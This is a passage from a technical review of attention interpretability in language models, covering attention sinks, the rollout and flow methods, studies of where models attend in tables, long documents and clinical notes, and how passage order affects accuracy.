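One artificial task can't show how many heads in real models work this way, but the apostrophe head clearly behaves similarly. Ran-Milo also cites a head in Llama 2 7B, described by Guo and colleagues in 2024, that attends almost entirely to the first token on Wikipedia text but has varied attention patterns on computer code. In *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* (2026), Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues proved a more general link. Under mild conditions, which they checked in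 pretrained models, a head outputs zero at some tokens if and only if it has a sink.

Gu and colleagues compare the first token to a bias, a constant that a model adds regardless of the input. The first token can attend only to itself, so its vector at each layer is the same in every document that begins with that token. It can therefore provide a fixed key that absorbs attention, while its value adds little. When the researchers trained models with sigmoid attention, which gives each token a weight between 0 and 1 without requiring the weights to add up to 1, no sinks formed in models of up to a billion parameters.

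In GPT-2, part of the mechanism is literally a bias. The model adds a learned constant to every query, and Ran-Milo and colleagues found that this constant lines up with the key at the first position. They then changed parts of the model and measured the first token's average share again:

| Change to GPT-2 | Attention to the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Set the query constant to zero | 0.251 |
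| Give the first token the second token's position signal | 0.017 |
| Erase the identity of the first token | 0.561 |

The sink therefore depends on the token's position and hardly on the word itself. Many other models without a query constant also form sinks, so Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that different architectures must produce them in different ways.

Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks protect a model from over-mixing. Each attention head blends vectors from different tokens, and repeating this in layer after layer can make the vectors too similar to tell apart. Putting weight on a token with a short value vector slows this down. To test this, they changed one word in a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", and followed the effect through Gemma 7B. The change altered the other tokens' vectors much more when they removed the marker at the beginning of the text, which also removed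 the sink.

That test has a weakness, because removing the marker may disrupt the model in other ways. Barbero and colleagues trained a small model with the marker always in the first position. Removing it afterwards eliminated the sinks, but also made the model far worse at predicting text, raising its loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

A better test comes from their prediction that models trained on longer texts should have more sinks, since longer texts allow more mixing. They trained models of about 120 million parameters on the same total amount of text, split into pieces of a different length for each model. Sinks were almost absent in the model trained on 128-token pieces and much more common in the models trained on longer pieces. All the models predicted text about equally well.

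They also predicted more sinks in larger models, and the Llama 3.1 results fit that prediction. But Gu and colleagues compared five model families and found this trend only in Pythia. The different thresholds may explain some of the disagreement, because if nearly every head in a family passes the 0.3 threshold, the share that passes can't increase much with model size.

Súkeník and colleagues found that spreading attention out doesn't always make tokens more similar, which qualifies the over-mixing account. They compared attention spread evenly over all earlier text with attention in which each token attends only to itself. If a head subtracts part of what makes each token distinctive, it can reduce the differences between tokens more when they attend only to themselves than when attention is even. But in most of the heads they measured in Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B, GPT2-XL and Mistral 7B, more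 even attention did make the tokens more similar.

A token can also avoid mixing by attending to itself, so over-mixing alone doesn't explain why sinks are so common. Súkeník and colleagues find heads that work this way. But they calculate that in a wide range of settings, a token needs smaller learned weights to attend to a sink than to itself, and training tends to favour smaller weights.

These three accounts are largely compatible. The bias account describes how a model makes a sink, and the other two describe how the sink helps the model. The experiments with ReLU and sigmoid attention can't distinguish between those two, because when the weights don't have to add up to a fixed total, a head can both stay inactive and avoid mixing by giving every token a weight near zero. On all three accounts, most of the weight on a sink is attention that the head didn't use to gather information.

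Leaving the first token out of a heat map therefore makes sense, but rescaling the remaining weights can mislead. Suppose a head gives 0.95 of its attention to the first token, 0.04 to clause 14.2 and 0.01 to the rest of the contract. If a researcher drops the first token and rescales the other weights to sum to 1, the clause's share becomes 0.8. The head then appears to concentrate on the clause, although it was nearly inactive. Reporting the first token's share next to the map avoids this. That share is also informative, since it often grows when the context is irrelevant.

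Some newer designs have little or no attention sink. Ran-Milo gives the example of gated attention, in which the model can scale down a head's output directly. A map from such a model may look more focused on the document than one from Llama, even if both models use the document equally.

### Information gathered from other tokens

Value lengths correct the map of one layer, but that layer's tokens already contain information from elsewhere. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to trace it back to the original text, called attention rollout and attention flow. Both start from the fact that a layer adds its attention output to the vector already at each position. To represent this, they average each layer's attention matrix, itself averaged over heads, with the identity matrix, in which every token gives itself a weight of 1. Rollout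 then multiplies the matrices together:

$$\hat A_\ell=\tfrac12A_\ell+\tfrac12I,\qquad R=\hat A_L\hat A_{L-1}\cdots\hat A_1$$

Here $A_\ell$ is the attention matrix of layer $\ell$, $I$ is the identity matrix and $L$ is the number of layers. Each row of $R$ divides a final token's score among the original tokens.

In a simple example, a two-layer model reads a contract clause that contains a figure, such as "60", and ends in a full stop. In layer 1, the full stop puts 0.8 of its attention weight on the figure and 0.2 on itself, and the answer token attends only to itself. In layer 2, the answer token puts 0.9 of its weight on the full stop and 0.1 on itself.

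After averaging with the identity matrix, the answer token's weights in layer 2 are 0.45 for the full stop and 0.55 for itself. The full stop's weights in layer 1 are 0.4 for the figure and 0.6 for itself. The answer token still gives itself 1 in layer 1. Rollout multiplies the weights along each path back to the text:

- The figure gets 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.18.
- The full stop gets 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.27.
- The answer token gets 0.55 × 1 = 0.55.

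The figure scores 0.18 even though the answer token never attended to it directly. If several paths led to the same token, rollout would add them up.

Attention flow treats the same weights as the capacities of pipes and asks how much could flow from the answer token to each original token. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe allows, so the figure gets the smaller of 0.45 and 0.4:

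| Original token | Layer 2 attention | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure | 0 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| Full stop | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Answer token | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The flow scores add up to 1.40 because the method calculates each token's maximum separately. They are upper limits on what could have passed through the network, so they aren't shares of a total.

On an ordinary heat map of layer 2, only the full stop would stand out in the clause. A reader could not tell from the weights whether it was punctuation with a short value vector, like the full stops in BERT, or carried the figure, because the weights would be the same in both cases.

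### What rollout leaves out

Rollout can't settle this either, because it uses only attention weights. If the full stop's value vector were close to zero, almost no information about the figure would reach the answer token through that path, but the rollout score would still be 0.18. *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout* (Biccari, Huang and Zuazua, 2026) lists other parts of the model that rollout omits: the output matrices, the steps that rescale vectors between layers, and the feed-forward networks. A feed-forward network could amplify or erase the information about the figure without changing the rollout score. In hybrid models, some influence also travels outside attention.

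Averaging the attention matrix equally with the identity matrix also assumes that attention and the existing vector each supply half of the result in every layer. But when all the heads at a token attend to a sink with a very short value vector, the existing vector supplies nearly all of it.

This becomes a serious problem in models that read from left to right. Suppose every token gives half its attention to the first token in each layer. After averaging with the identity matrix, a quarter of each later token's score moves to the first token in every layer and stays there, because the first token attends only to itself. Over 32 layers, the share left for the rest of the document is 0.75³², or about 0.01%. Rollout would then attribute the answer almost entirely to a token that may have contributed almost nothing. Abnar and Zuidema warned that both of their methods favour early tokens in such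 models, and advised adjusting for how many tokens each position can attend to.

### How rollout and flow did in tests

Abnar and Zuidema tested their methods on a small six-layer model in which tokens could attend to those before and after them. The model read the beginning of a sentence and predicted whether the next verb should be singular or plural, with 96% accuracy. To measure each word's importance, they replaced the word with an "unknown" symbol and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. They then compared the importance rankings with the attention scores for 2,000 sentences.

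In the last layer, ordinary attention had an average rank correlation of 0.29 with the importance scores, compared with 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. But in this small model, ordinary attention in the first layer reached 0.69, nearly as high as the two methods that trace attention through all six layers. The first layer's inputs haven't yet mixed information from different tokens, so each weight still refers to one word.

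The advantage of the new methods almost disappeared in DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, on sentiment classification. This time Abnar and Zuidema measured each token's importance using gradients, which estimate how much a small change to the token would affect the output. In the last layer, the correlations with this measure were 0.09 for ordinary attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow, too low for any of them to rank words usefully.

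Biccari and colleagues found that rollout gave every token nearly the same row of scores in deeper models. They trained models of 3 to 20 layers to predict people's ages from 72 blood measurements and similar variables, with one token for each variable. They then measured the largest difference between any two rows, on a scale from 0 for identical rows to 1 for rows with nothing in common. This difference fell from 0.17 with 3 layers to 0.00076 with 11 and 0.0000015 with 20, while the models' accuracy hardly changed. If the same happened in a document, the rollout map would look almost identical whichever word of the answer a researcher started from.

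They also found that rollout agreed only partly with a gradient method. The two shared between half and three-quarters of their six top variables on average, but the correlation between their full rankings was close to zero. These models processed tables, so the result may not carry over to language, but multiplying many such matrices together narrows the differences regardless of what the tokens represent.

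There is less evidence for models that generate text. In *ATMAN*, Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues (2023) used GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model, to compare methods for finding the part of a paragraph that contains the answer to a question. They considered rollout too poor to include in the scored comparison. In their view, it often highlights irrelevant tokens, partly because it produces the same map whichever output a researcher wants to explain. For example, at the final position of a contract prompt, rollout gives the same scores for why the model favoured "sixty" as for why it didn't choose "ninety".

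Deiseroth and colleagues ruled out flow as infeasible to compute. Abnar and Zuidema estimate that doubling a document's length multiplies the computation by four for rollout and by sixteen for flow.

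## Observational studies of where models attend on different tasks

Many studies run a model without changing it, record its attention weights and look for patterns. Most measure only the attention weights, so a token with a large weight may still contribute little. The main study of tables also measures the vectors that the attention heads copy.

### Questions about long articles

LooGLE is a benchmark of questions about long articles, with labels on the sentences that support each answer. Luo and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B an article followed by a question, and measured each head's attention from the question to the labelled sentences. They found the middle-layer heads described earlier in all three models. These heads were already attending more to the relevant text while the model read the question, before it had written any of the answer.

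Some LooGLE questions need only one sentence or paragraph, while others need information from several parts of the article. To compare them, Luo and colleagues used heads from the 14th layer of Llama-3.1-8B and articles with similar numbers of sentences. They ranked the sentences by attention and counted how many it took to reach 80% of the total. The average was 39 sentences for single-passage questions and 63 for the others.

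The difference is in the expected direction if attention follows the information a question needs. But 39 sentences is far more than the one sentence or paragraph that holds the answer, so even a map from these relatively good heads would highlight dozens of irrelevant sentences. The two groups also contained different questions. When a question mentions several events, the model may attend to every sentence about any of them, whether or not it combines the information.

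The choice of layer made a large difference when Luo and colleagues used attention to select text. Each question came with 100 short Wikipedia passages. They used heads from one layer to select the passages to keep, and Llama-3.1-8B answered from those. The table shows average accuracy over five question sets, before any training of the heads. The passage counts are estimates based on the share of text kept.

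| Layer used to select passages | Passages kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 3 | 12.4% |
| 14 | about 16 | 44.2% |
| 16 | about 5 | 40.9% |
| 24 | about 0.5 | 26.2% |
| 32 | about 0.5 | 26.1% |

The model scored 24.3% with no passages and 42.3% with all 100. With the passages chosen by layer 8, it scored lower than with none, presumably because they misled it. Layers 24 and 32 kept so little text that the model was mostly answering from memory.

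That doesn't prove the late layers ranked the passages badly. If the instruction contains a strong attention sink, the instruction alone can nearly reach the system's 95% cut-off, and the system then discards even a correctly ranked passage.

### When nothing in the context is relevant

As described earlier, the first token's weight rises as passages become less relevant, but this is a coarse signal. Luo and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA and PopQA, two sets of factual questions. The first token's share was fairly stable whether the passages ranked 1–20, 41–60 or 81–100 in the search results, and it rose substantially only with 20 random passages from Wikipedia.

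A large share of attention on the first token might help someone detect that the model was given the wrong document, but probably not that the right contract had no termination clause, since the rest of the contract would still be related to the question.

The untrained heads, which still favoured some passages when all were irrelevant, also changed their selection when the passages were reordered, an instability that a single attention map cannot show. Luo and colleagues therefore ran the selection on three orderings to label passages as relevant or irrelevant for training, and accepted only the passages that the heads kept every time.

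After training, attention on the passages became a useful predictor of whether the model would answer correctly. On HotpotQA, answers scored an average of 0.13 out of 1 when the passages received less than 10% of the attention, and 0.91 when they received more than 90%. Across all questions, the correlation between attention on the passages and answer score was only 0.35. These results come from the trained attention layer, so an ordinary model's attention may be a poorer predictor.

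### Questions that take several steps

Fu and colleagues studied where models attend when a question takes more than one step to answer. Their example is "What was the population of Chicago when the Great Fire happened?" To answer it from a document, a model has to find that the fire happened in 1871 and then find the population in that year. They used questions of this kind from MuSiQue, a dataset that splits each question into simpler ones and identifies the paragraph that answers each. For every layer of Llama-3.2 3B, Qwen-2.5 3B and Mistral 7B, they ranked the paragraphs by attention and recorded the average rank of the right paragraph for each step.

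In all three models, earlier layers generally attended more to the paragraph for the first step and later layers more to those for the dependent steps, as described above for Llama.

Fu and colleagues explain this order by how information builds up across layers. In the Chicago example, the question's tokens would first pick up the year from the paragraph about the fire. Later layers could then use the year to find the right population figure. The order of the layers fits this account, but the evidence for the order comes from smooth curves fitted to the average ranks. These curves show a general trend and don't identify a layer where the model moves from one step to the next. Testing the explanation would require hiding the paragraph about the fire and checking whether the later layers still found the right population figure.

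If the explanation is right, a map from the most accurate layer could be misleading. Fu and colleagues point out that background information, such as the date of the fire, is unlikely to get much attention in that layer because the model has already absorbed it in earlier ones. Their search system, AttentionRetriever, is designed to avoid this by combining the layers that worked best for the different steps. It also retrieves paragraphs that mention the same people, places or things as the highest-scoring sentences.

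### Documents of about 100,000 tokens

Fu and colleagues hid one sentence, called a needle, in documents of about 100,000 tokens and asked Llama-3.2-3B about it. They counted the heads whose largest attention weight fell on the needle. The count did not drop when the needle was in the middle of the document, where models often fail to use information in their answers.

This result is compatible with Chen and colleagues' finding that passages in the middle get less weight overall, because a few heads can focus on one sentence while most of the attention goes to the beginning and end. But counting those heads doesn't show whether the model used the sentence they focused on.

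Needle tests are also fairly easy, because the standard question repeats words from the hidden sentence. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) found that attention to distant text mostly follows exact repeated words. To correct for the tendency to attend to nearby text, it compared the weight on each token with the same head's average at that distance, excluding attention sinks. In a 7-billion-parameter model reading prose, the heads that look up earlier text gave more weight to places that matched a longer run of the most recent words.

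The same paper tested questions that described an item without sharing any content word with it. Each document also contained three decoys in the same format. The models answered correctly at least 90% of the time when the item was about 1,000 tokens back, but almost never when it was 32,000 or 128,000 tokens back.

In a very long contract, a model might find a distant termination clause when someone asks "When can the parties terminate?" but miss it when they ask "How do we get out of this deal?" Attention focused sharply on the clause for the first question would be weak evidence that the model could find it by its meaning, because the model may only be matching the word "terminate."

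Fu and colleagues got less encouraging results with ordinary questions about very long documents. They wrote 140 questions about 35 financial, academic, government and legal documents averaging 106,000 words, and compared two versions of their system. One scored sentences by attention in Llama-3.2 3B. The other used embeddings, a standard search method that turns the question and each sentence into vectors and measures how similar they are. Attention had a higher average retrieval score than embeddings across six datasets, including this one (0.528 out of 1 against 0.448), but a lower score on the very long documents alone (0.391 against 0.424).

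With only 140 questions, that gap could easily be due to chance. Some of the documents also exceeded the model's input limit, so the system had to approximate the attention. Even so, the clear advantage attention had on each of the five sets of shorter documents disappeared here.

### Tables

Tables are convenient for studying attention because the answer to a question is often in a single cell. In *A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026) ran 16 open models on 2,000 examples from four benchmarks. Three of the benchmarks ask questions about a table, and the fourth asks whether a statement about a table is true. The inputs were short, with benchmark averages ranging from 651 to 1,012 tokens.

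Each prompt consisted of a system prompt with general instructions, the table and the question. The researchers measured how much attention the tokens of the model's reply gave each part. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the table's share was highest in the earliest layers, fell, rose to a smaller peak around layers 10 to 15, and settled at a lower level. The system prompt received more attention than either the table or the question in all but the middle layers, although it contained no information about the answer. Wang, Qin and colleagues attribute this to the attention sink.

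They used entropy to measure how concentrated the attention was within the table:

$$\mathcal H=-\sum_{j\in T}p_j\log p_j$$

Here $T$ is the set of tokens in the table and $p_j$ is token $j$'s share of the attention that the table receives. For a table of four tokens, the entropy is 1.39 if the shares are 0.25 each, and 0.17 if one token has 0.97 and the other three have 0.01 each. Since the shares sum to 1 within the table, a layer can have low entropy even when the table gets little attention overall.

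Attention entropy was lowest in the middle layers. For example, when Llama-3.1-8B was given a table of figure skating medals at the Asian Winter Games and the question "which nation won the most gold medals?", attention in the first layer was spread across the whole table. By layer 14 it had concentrated on the "China" cell and the "Gold" column header, and in later layers it spread out a little again.

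The model may have attended to that cell because it found the right row and column, but China is also in the first row of the table and won the most medals overall, and either fact could explain the attention.

A larger check gave weaker results. Wang, Qin and colleagues took 200 questions that required looking up a cell and listed the 20 cells with the most attention in layers 10 to 15. One of these cells matched the model's answer in 53.0% of cases for Llama and 43.9% for Qwen. The medals table has only 48 cells, so a random selection of 20 would include any given cell 42% of the time. A random selection would be less likely to include it in a larger table, but without a figure for chance across the 200 questions, it is hard to know how precise the attention was.

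When those layers attended to the correct cell, Llama answered correctly 65.6% of the time and Qwen 71.2%. The layers had missed the correct cell in 52.8% of Llama's wrong answers and 74.4% of Qwen's. So in nearly half of Llama's errors, the correct cell was among those with the most attention. The study does not report the models' accuracy when the layers missed the correct cell, so we can't tell whether attending to it improved accuracy.

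The researchers got different results when they measured contributions by vector length, much as Kobayashi and colleagues had done. They added up the vectors for each part of the prompt before measuring the length, so contributions in opposite directions could cancel. The system prompt contributed little in every layer despite its large share of attention. The table's contribution grew in the later layers and peaked near the end, where its share of attention was low.

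A map of attention weights would therefore overstate the importance of the system prompt and understate that of the table. The comparison between layers is less certain because the vectors in such models usually get longer from layer to layer, which could explain some of the growth.

All 16 models showed the same general pattern. Within a family, the second peak in attention to the table came later in larger models, and attention stayed concentrated over more layers. Models with extra training on tables generally gave the table more attention than the models they were based on.

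Attention was also more spread out when the same tables were in HTML instead of Markdown, a simpler text format. Some of this difference may come from length alone, because HTML uses more tokens to mark rows and cells, and attention entropy tends to rise with the number of tokens. The wider spread did not come with noticeably worse answers, as accuracy differed by about two points or less when the models answered directly.

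Asking the models to reason step by step raised their attention to the table in the middle and late layers. It also raised accuracy, from 62.2% to 67.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 69.8% to 82.3% for Table-R1-7B, a model trained specifically on tables. But the reasoning often refers to the table, which could explain the extra attention.

To check this, Wang, Qin and colleagues measured attention only from the tokens of the final answer. Reasoning raised the table's share there in the first few layers but slightly lowered it in the middle and late ones. They suggest that the model had already collected the relevant information in its reasoning, so the later layers could attend to the reasoning instead of the table. Their measure can't confirm this because it counts only shares of attention within the prompt, which excludes the reasoning. But if they are right, an attention map of the final answer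 could miss table cells that the model used while reasoning.

### Scientific reviews

An early study of attention during evaluation comes from Yuan, Liu and Neubig (2021), in *Can We Automate Scientific Reviewing?* They trained BART, a language model with one part for reading and another for writing, to produce reviews of machine-learning papers. One version also labelled each part of its review with the aspect it was discussing, such as originality or clarity. The researchers then looked at where the model attended in the paper as it wrote about each aspect:

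| Aspect of the review | Where the model attended |
|---|---|
| Summary | Sentences with phrases such as "we propose" |
| Originality | Previous work and the paper's contributions |
| Substance | Experimental settings and the number of experiments |
| Comparison with other work | Places containing "et al." |

A human reviewer might well look in the same places, but the model received at most 30 sentences from the paper. A program chose them from those containing one of 48 keywords, including "propose", "introduce", "experiment" and "compare". As a result, sentences with phrases like "we propose" were much more common in the model's input than in the original paper.

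Yuan and colleagues combined the weights by taking the largest one over all heads and all the tokens involved, which also made strong patterns more likely.

The system attended to sensible places, but its criticisms were not reliable. For 28 papers, an author judged whether the reasons given for negative comments were valid. The version of the system used for the attention maps scored 34%, compared with 76% for human reviewers. Authors may judge criticism of their own work harshly, but they rated both the system's reviews and the human ones.

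The sentence "The paper is well-written and easy to follow" appeared in more than 90% of the generated reviews and in the reviews of more than 10% of the training papers. The model had probably learned to write it for almost any paper, whatever part of the paper it attended to at the time.

### Clinical notes

A hospital record consists of many documents, so researchers can see how attention changes as new ones arrive. Hernandez Caralt, Ng and Rei (2024), in *Continuous Predictive Modeling of Clinical Notes and ICD Codes*, trained a model to predict which of the 50 most common diagnosis and procedure codes a patient would have by the end of a hospital stay. The model converts each chunk of up to 512 tokens into a single vector, then calculates separate attention weights over the chunks for each code. The attention map therefore shows which notes the model attended to, but not which words.

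When the model had only the notes from the first two days, it attended most to reports of diagnostic tests, including radiology reports and echocardiograms (ultrasound examinations of the heart). When the record included the discharge summary, which doctors write at the end of the stay, most of the attention moved to that document.

The model's accuracy supports the idea that the discharge summary mattered most. Its F1 score, which combines the share of correct codes it found with the share of its predictions that were correct, rose from 53.5% to 70.3% when the summary was added to the other notes. With the summary available, the model did almost exactly as well using only the last 16 chunks as using the entire record. With only the first two days of notes, limiting it to the last 16 chunks lowered its score from 46.2% to 33.5%.

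Hernandez Caralt and colleagues averaged the attention over all 50 codes, which may hide differences between codes. For example, a code for a heart condition might still depend heavily on an echocardiogram after the summary is available. The weights may also understate the influence of earlier notes, because an earlier attention layer has already mixed information from those notes into the vectors for the summary.

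### Selected examples

Papers often illustrate a method with a few attention maps, and it can be hard to know how typical these are. *Revisiting Long-context Modeling from Context Denoising Perspective* (2025) compares maps of a 12,000-token input, divided into 46 chunks, before and after a new kind of training. Before this training, the question attended mostly to itself, and afterwards it attended more to the relevant chunks. The paper shows the 24th layer because the training's effect is clearest there. The maps therefore show that one layer changed as intended, but the other layers may have changed less or differently.

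*DocSEAM* (2026) presents a system for reading multi-page documents and shows attention at four layers for one question whose answer runs across a page break. The system's attention settled on the right passage by layer 7, while the comparison model's did so around layer 11 and still covered some irrelevant text at layer 19. The example usefully illustrates what the system can do, but one question isn't enough to establish that it usually finds the passage earlier.

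Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing the layers and documents in advance and reporting results for all of them. Much larger samples are practical, at least with open models. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) uses 67 models and 850 documents to compare how much attention each token receives from a model as a whole.

### Averages over heads

Studies with large samples usually average attention, which can hide the heads that matter. In *Characterize Then Distill* (2026), a language model assigns codes to 92 notes. The paper measures attention at the point where the code being written first differs from a similar code the model mentioned earlier. One head gave 33% of its attention to those earlier mentions. The average was 7.4% for 16 heads chosen for their importance in telling such codes apart, and 2% for a random group.

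Averaging over every head would probably have hidden the one head that attended strongly to the alternative. Nirujan and colleagues' averages for sections of 10,304 bug reports have the same limitation.

Using only the most striking head could mislead, because a model with hundreds of heads is likely to have at least one that attends strongly to almost any feature a researcher looks for. *Characterize Then Distill* reduces this risk by reporting the random group alongside the selected heads and giving the range across notes. For the most striking head, the share was between 20% and 45% in the middle four-fifths of the notes.

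### Attention and cause

The paper calls its attention results for another part of the task descriptive, because the researchers did not change the attention to see what would happen. Nearly all the patterns in these studies are descriptive in the same way. A model might attend to the "China" cell to find the answer, or it might arrive at China some other way and then attend to the matching cell.

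The link between attention and accuracy is similarly ambiguous. If models answer less accurately when they attend to the wrong cells, the misplaced attention may cause the errors, but a confusing table or an unusually worded question could also cause both. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers have to change what the model can attend to and measure the effect on its answers. Wang, Qin and colleagues did this in a separate experiment by blocking attention to the table in different groups of layers.

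## Experiments that change the order and layout of a document

Researchers can test an attention map by moving text within the document. Suppose a researcher moves a clause from near the end of a contract to the middle and asks the model the same question. If the area of high attention moves with the clause, the model is responding to what the clause says. If it stays near the end, over whatever clause is there now, the model is responding to position. The researcher can also check whether the answer is still correct. To test the effect of layout, the researcher can change the headings or formatting, keep the words the same, and compare the results.

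### More attention to the first and last passages

Yi, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Basin*, gave ten open models a question with a list of separate passages. The models had 1.5 to 13 billion parameters and came from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral, DeepSeek and InternLM families. In all ten models, the question attended more to the passages at the beginning and end of the list than to those in the middle. Yi and colleagues call this pattern the attention basin.

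*Position Bias Mitigates Position Bias* (2025) gives the usual explanation for such patterns. Attention sinks draw weight to the beginning, while the left-to-right design and the way models encode distance favour recent text. But the sink can't fully explain the pattern here, because an instruction came before the first passage, so the first token was outside the list.

Yi and colleagues then removed the punctuation, the capital letters and labels such as "Document [1]", so that 20 shuffled passages ran together as one block, and the basin disappeared. They conclude that models recognize the list as a set and favour its edges. A simpler possibility is that the extra attention was on the tokens that the test removed, since Chen and colleagues found with their null query that punctuation and titles attract attention even without a question.

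The paper also tests whether the basin is useful. For each model, the researchers measured how much attention each slot in the list usually gets in the first layer, which requires about 400 sample prompts. For each new question, a search system ranked the passages by relevance. The researchers put the top passage in the slot that usually gets the most attention, the second passage in the slot that gets the second most, and so on. The table shows accuracy averaged over the ten models, with five passages per question.

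| Order of the passages | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 42.6% | 32.8% |
| Most relevant first | 42.6% | 32.9% |
| Most relevant at the two ends | 42.9% | 32.1% |
| Most relevant last | 43.6% | 34.5% |
| Matched to the model's attention | 44.7% | 34.7% |

Ordering the passages to match the model's attention improved scores by about two points over a random order. Putting the best passage last, next to the question, achieves much of that gain without measuring attention. The attention-based order beat that order by 1.2 points on one dataset and 0.2 on the other. In 7 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, at least one of the simpler orders did better than the attention-based one.

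Yi and colleagues tested the link between attention and accuracy more directly by trying all six orders of two relevant passages and one irrelevant one. The models were more accurate in the orders where the relevant passages received the most attention. That fits their explanation, but changing the order may affect accuracy in other ways. They also offer a proof that more attention to the right passage makes the right answer more likely. However, the proof assumes most of what it needs to establish, namely that a passage contributes in proportion to its attention and that its contribution favours the answer.

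### Content against place

The same paper reports attention scores averaged over nine of the models. With the passages in random order, relevant ones received an average score of 0.0222, nearly four times the 0.0058 for irrelevant ones. Matching the order to the model's attention raised the average for relevant passages to 0.0236 and lowered the average for irrelevant ones to 0.0050. In these short lists, then, a passage's content affected its attention score much more than reordering did. Some of the difference between relevant and irrelevant passages may come from repeated words, since relevant passages tend to mention the people and places in the question. The averages also don't show the attention for each slot, where the effect of position could be larger.

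*Attention Instruction* (Zhang, Meng and Collier, 2024) gives a single example that suggests the opposite. In its map of a prompt with three documents, the middle document received the least attention wherever the answer was.

The main experiment is more informative. Its prompts identified one document as containing the answer, sometimes wrongly. Averaged over ten examples, Mistral-Instruct-v0.2's attention to the named document rose whether or not it contained the answer. Naming the right document raised Llama-2-chat's accuracy by 4 to 10 points, and naming a wrong one lowered it by as much as 25. Referring to the "midsection" of unlabelled documents had little effect. A dark patch on an attention map can therefore also result from an instruction, even a mistaken one.

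A few heads can attend to the right text wherever it is, as in Fu and colleagues' needle test, even if the average over heads shows a basin. The basin may also depend on the layer. When Yi and colleagues reordered passages using attention from different layers, the earliest layers gave the best accuracy. They argue that attention mostly reflects position in early layers and content in later ones. If so, a map averaged over every layer mixes the two, and a map from selected later heads may show hardly any basin.

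### How far "lost in the middle" still holds

In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues reported in *Lost in the Middle* that models answered best when the relevant document came first or last in the prompt and worst when it was in the middle. According to *Self-Describing Structured Data with Dual-Layer Guidance* (2026), the models tested included the open MPT-30B and LongChat-13B and the closed GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude-1.3. *Make Position Uninformative* (2026) reports that the score of Vicuna-7B, a model of the same generation, fell from 62.8% to 51.3% when the answer moved from the first of 20 documents to the fifteenth.

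Newer models do much better on this kind of test. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, again used 20 documents and put the one with the answer in the first, fifth, tenth, fifteenth or last place. They tried each place with the same 500 questions per language. The table shows the gap in percentage points between a model's best and worst places, without extended reasoning:

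| Model | English | Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 6.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.3 | 5.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 1.2 |

A gap of two points is only ten questions out of 500, and the best and worst of five places will nearly always differ a little by chance. Position therefore now has little or no effect on how well the large models answer English questions about 20 documents. The gaps in Arabic are harder to attribute to chance. Li and colleagues conclude that position barely affects models that reason at length before answering.

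Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, moved the task itself rather than the evidence and still found very large drops in accuracy in some models. They put a school maths problem either at the end of the prompt or in the middle, and ran 50 problems in each condition. When the other text in the prompt consisted of similar problems with worked solutions, 64,000 tokens in all, MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96% of the problems placed at the end and 8% of those in the middle. Its successor, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, went from 100% to 68%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.1 changed by four percentage points or less.

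But when the surrounding text was unanswered problems, all four newer models did worse in the middle, by 16 to 56 points depending on the model and the length.

When the problem is in the middle, the models seem to answer the wrong problem more than they fail to find information. Among the five older models in the study, 76% of the wrong answers for problems in the middle matched the answer to one of the surrounding problems, compared with 22% at the end. Adding a second copy of the problem at the end brought all nine models back to within four points of their usual accuracy, at least in prompts of 8,000 tokens. Putting a question halfway through a contract is therefore risky, even with a recent model, and much riskier than putting it after the contract to ask about a clause in the middle.

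Accuracy also differs between the two ends of the prompt. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) says that large models reading natural text are usually more accurate near the question than at the opening, but it reports a case where accuracy was higher at the opening.

### Patient records

This failure would be worrying in medical records, where an old diagnosis or a discontinued drug may be deep in the file. In *Inhibitory Attention for Clinical Long-Context Reasoning*, Basu (2026) measured how six models' accuracy on clinicians' questions varied with the position of the reference answer in each patient's timeline. Accuracy was highest (59.5%) when the answer was 20–30% of the way through the record and lowest (37.6%) when it was 70–80% through.

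Basu presents this 21.9-point gap as a clinical version of "lost in the middle", but the evidence for that is weak. Neither the best nor the worst tenth of the record is at an edge or in the exact middle. Accuracy averaged 43.2% across the middle of the timeline (30–70%), only two points below the 45.2% for the rest. With ten groups and wide margins of error, the best and worst would differ noticeably even if position had no effect.

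The study also left each answer where it was in the record, so the questions differed between positions, and some may have been harder. The average record had about 78,000 tokens, more than twice the limit of the 32,000-token version of GPT-4, so some answers may never have reached the model. GPT-4 and the other models tested, MPT-7B and two versions of Vicuna, are old. The result is a reason to test current models by moving facts within patient records, but it gives little idea of what such a test would find.

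### Answer options before the passage

Order has a clearer effect when it determines which tokens can attend to which. In Ok and Lee's multiple-choice test, described earlier, average accuracy fell from 69.3% to 54.5% when the passage came last, so that the options couldn't attend to it. The last token of the prompt can still attend to both the passage and the options, but it has to compare the passage with option vectors that contain no information about the passage.

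Ok and Lee tested two other explanations and found little evidence for either. To test whether the layout was unfamiliar to the models, they added five worked examples in that layout, which raised accuracy by only 3.1 points. To test whether the models failed to retain the options while processing the passage, as "lost in the middle" would suggest, they had the models repeat the options. The models did this slightly more accurately when the passage came last (94.7% against 93.5%).

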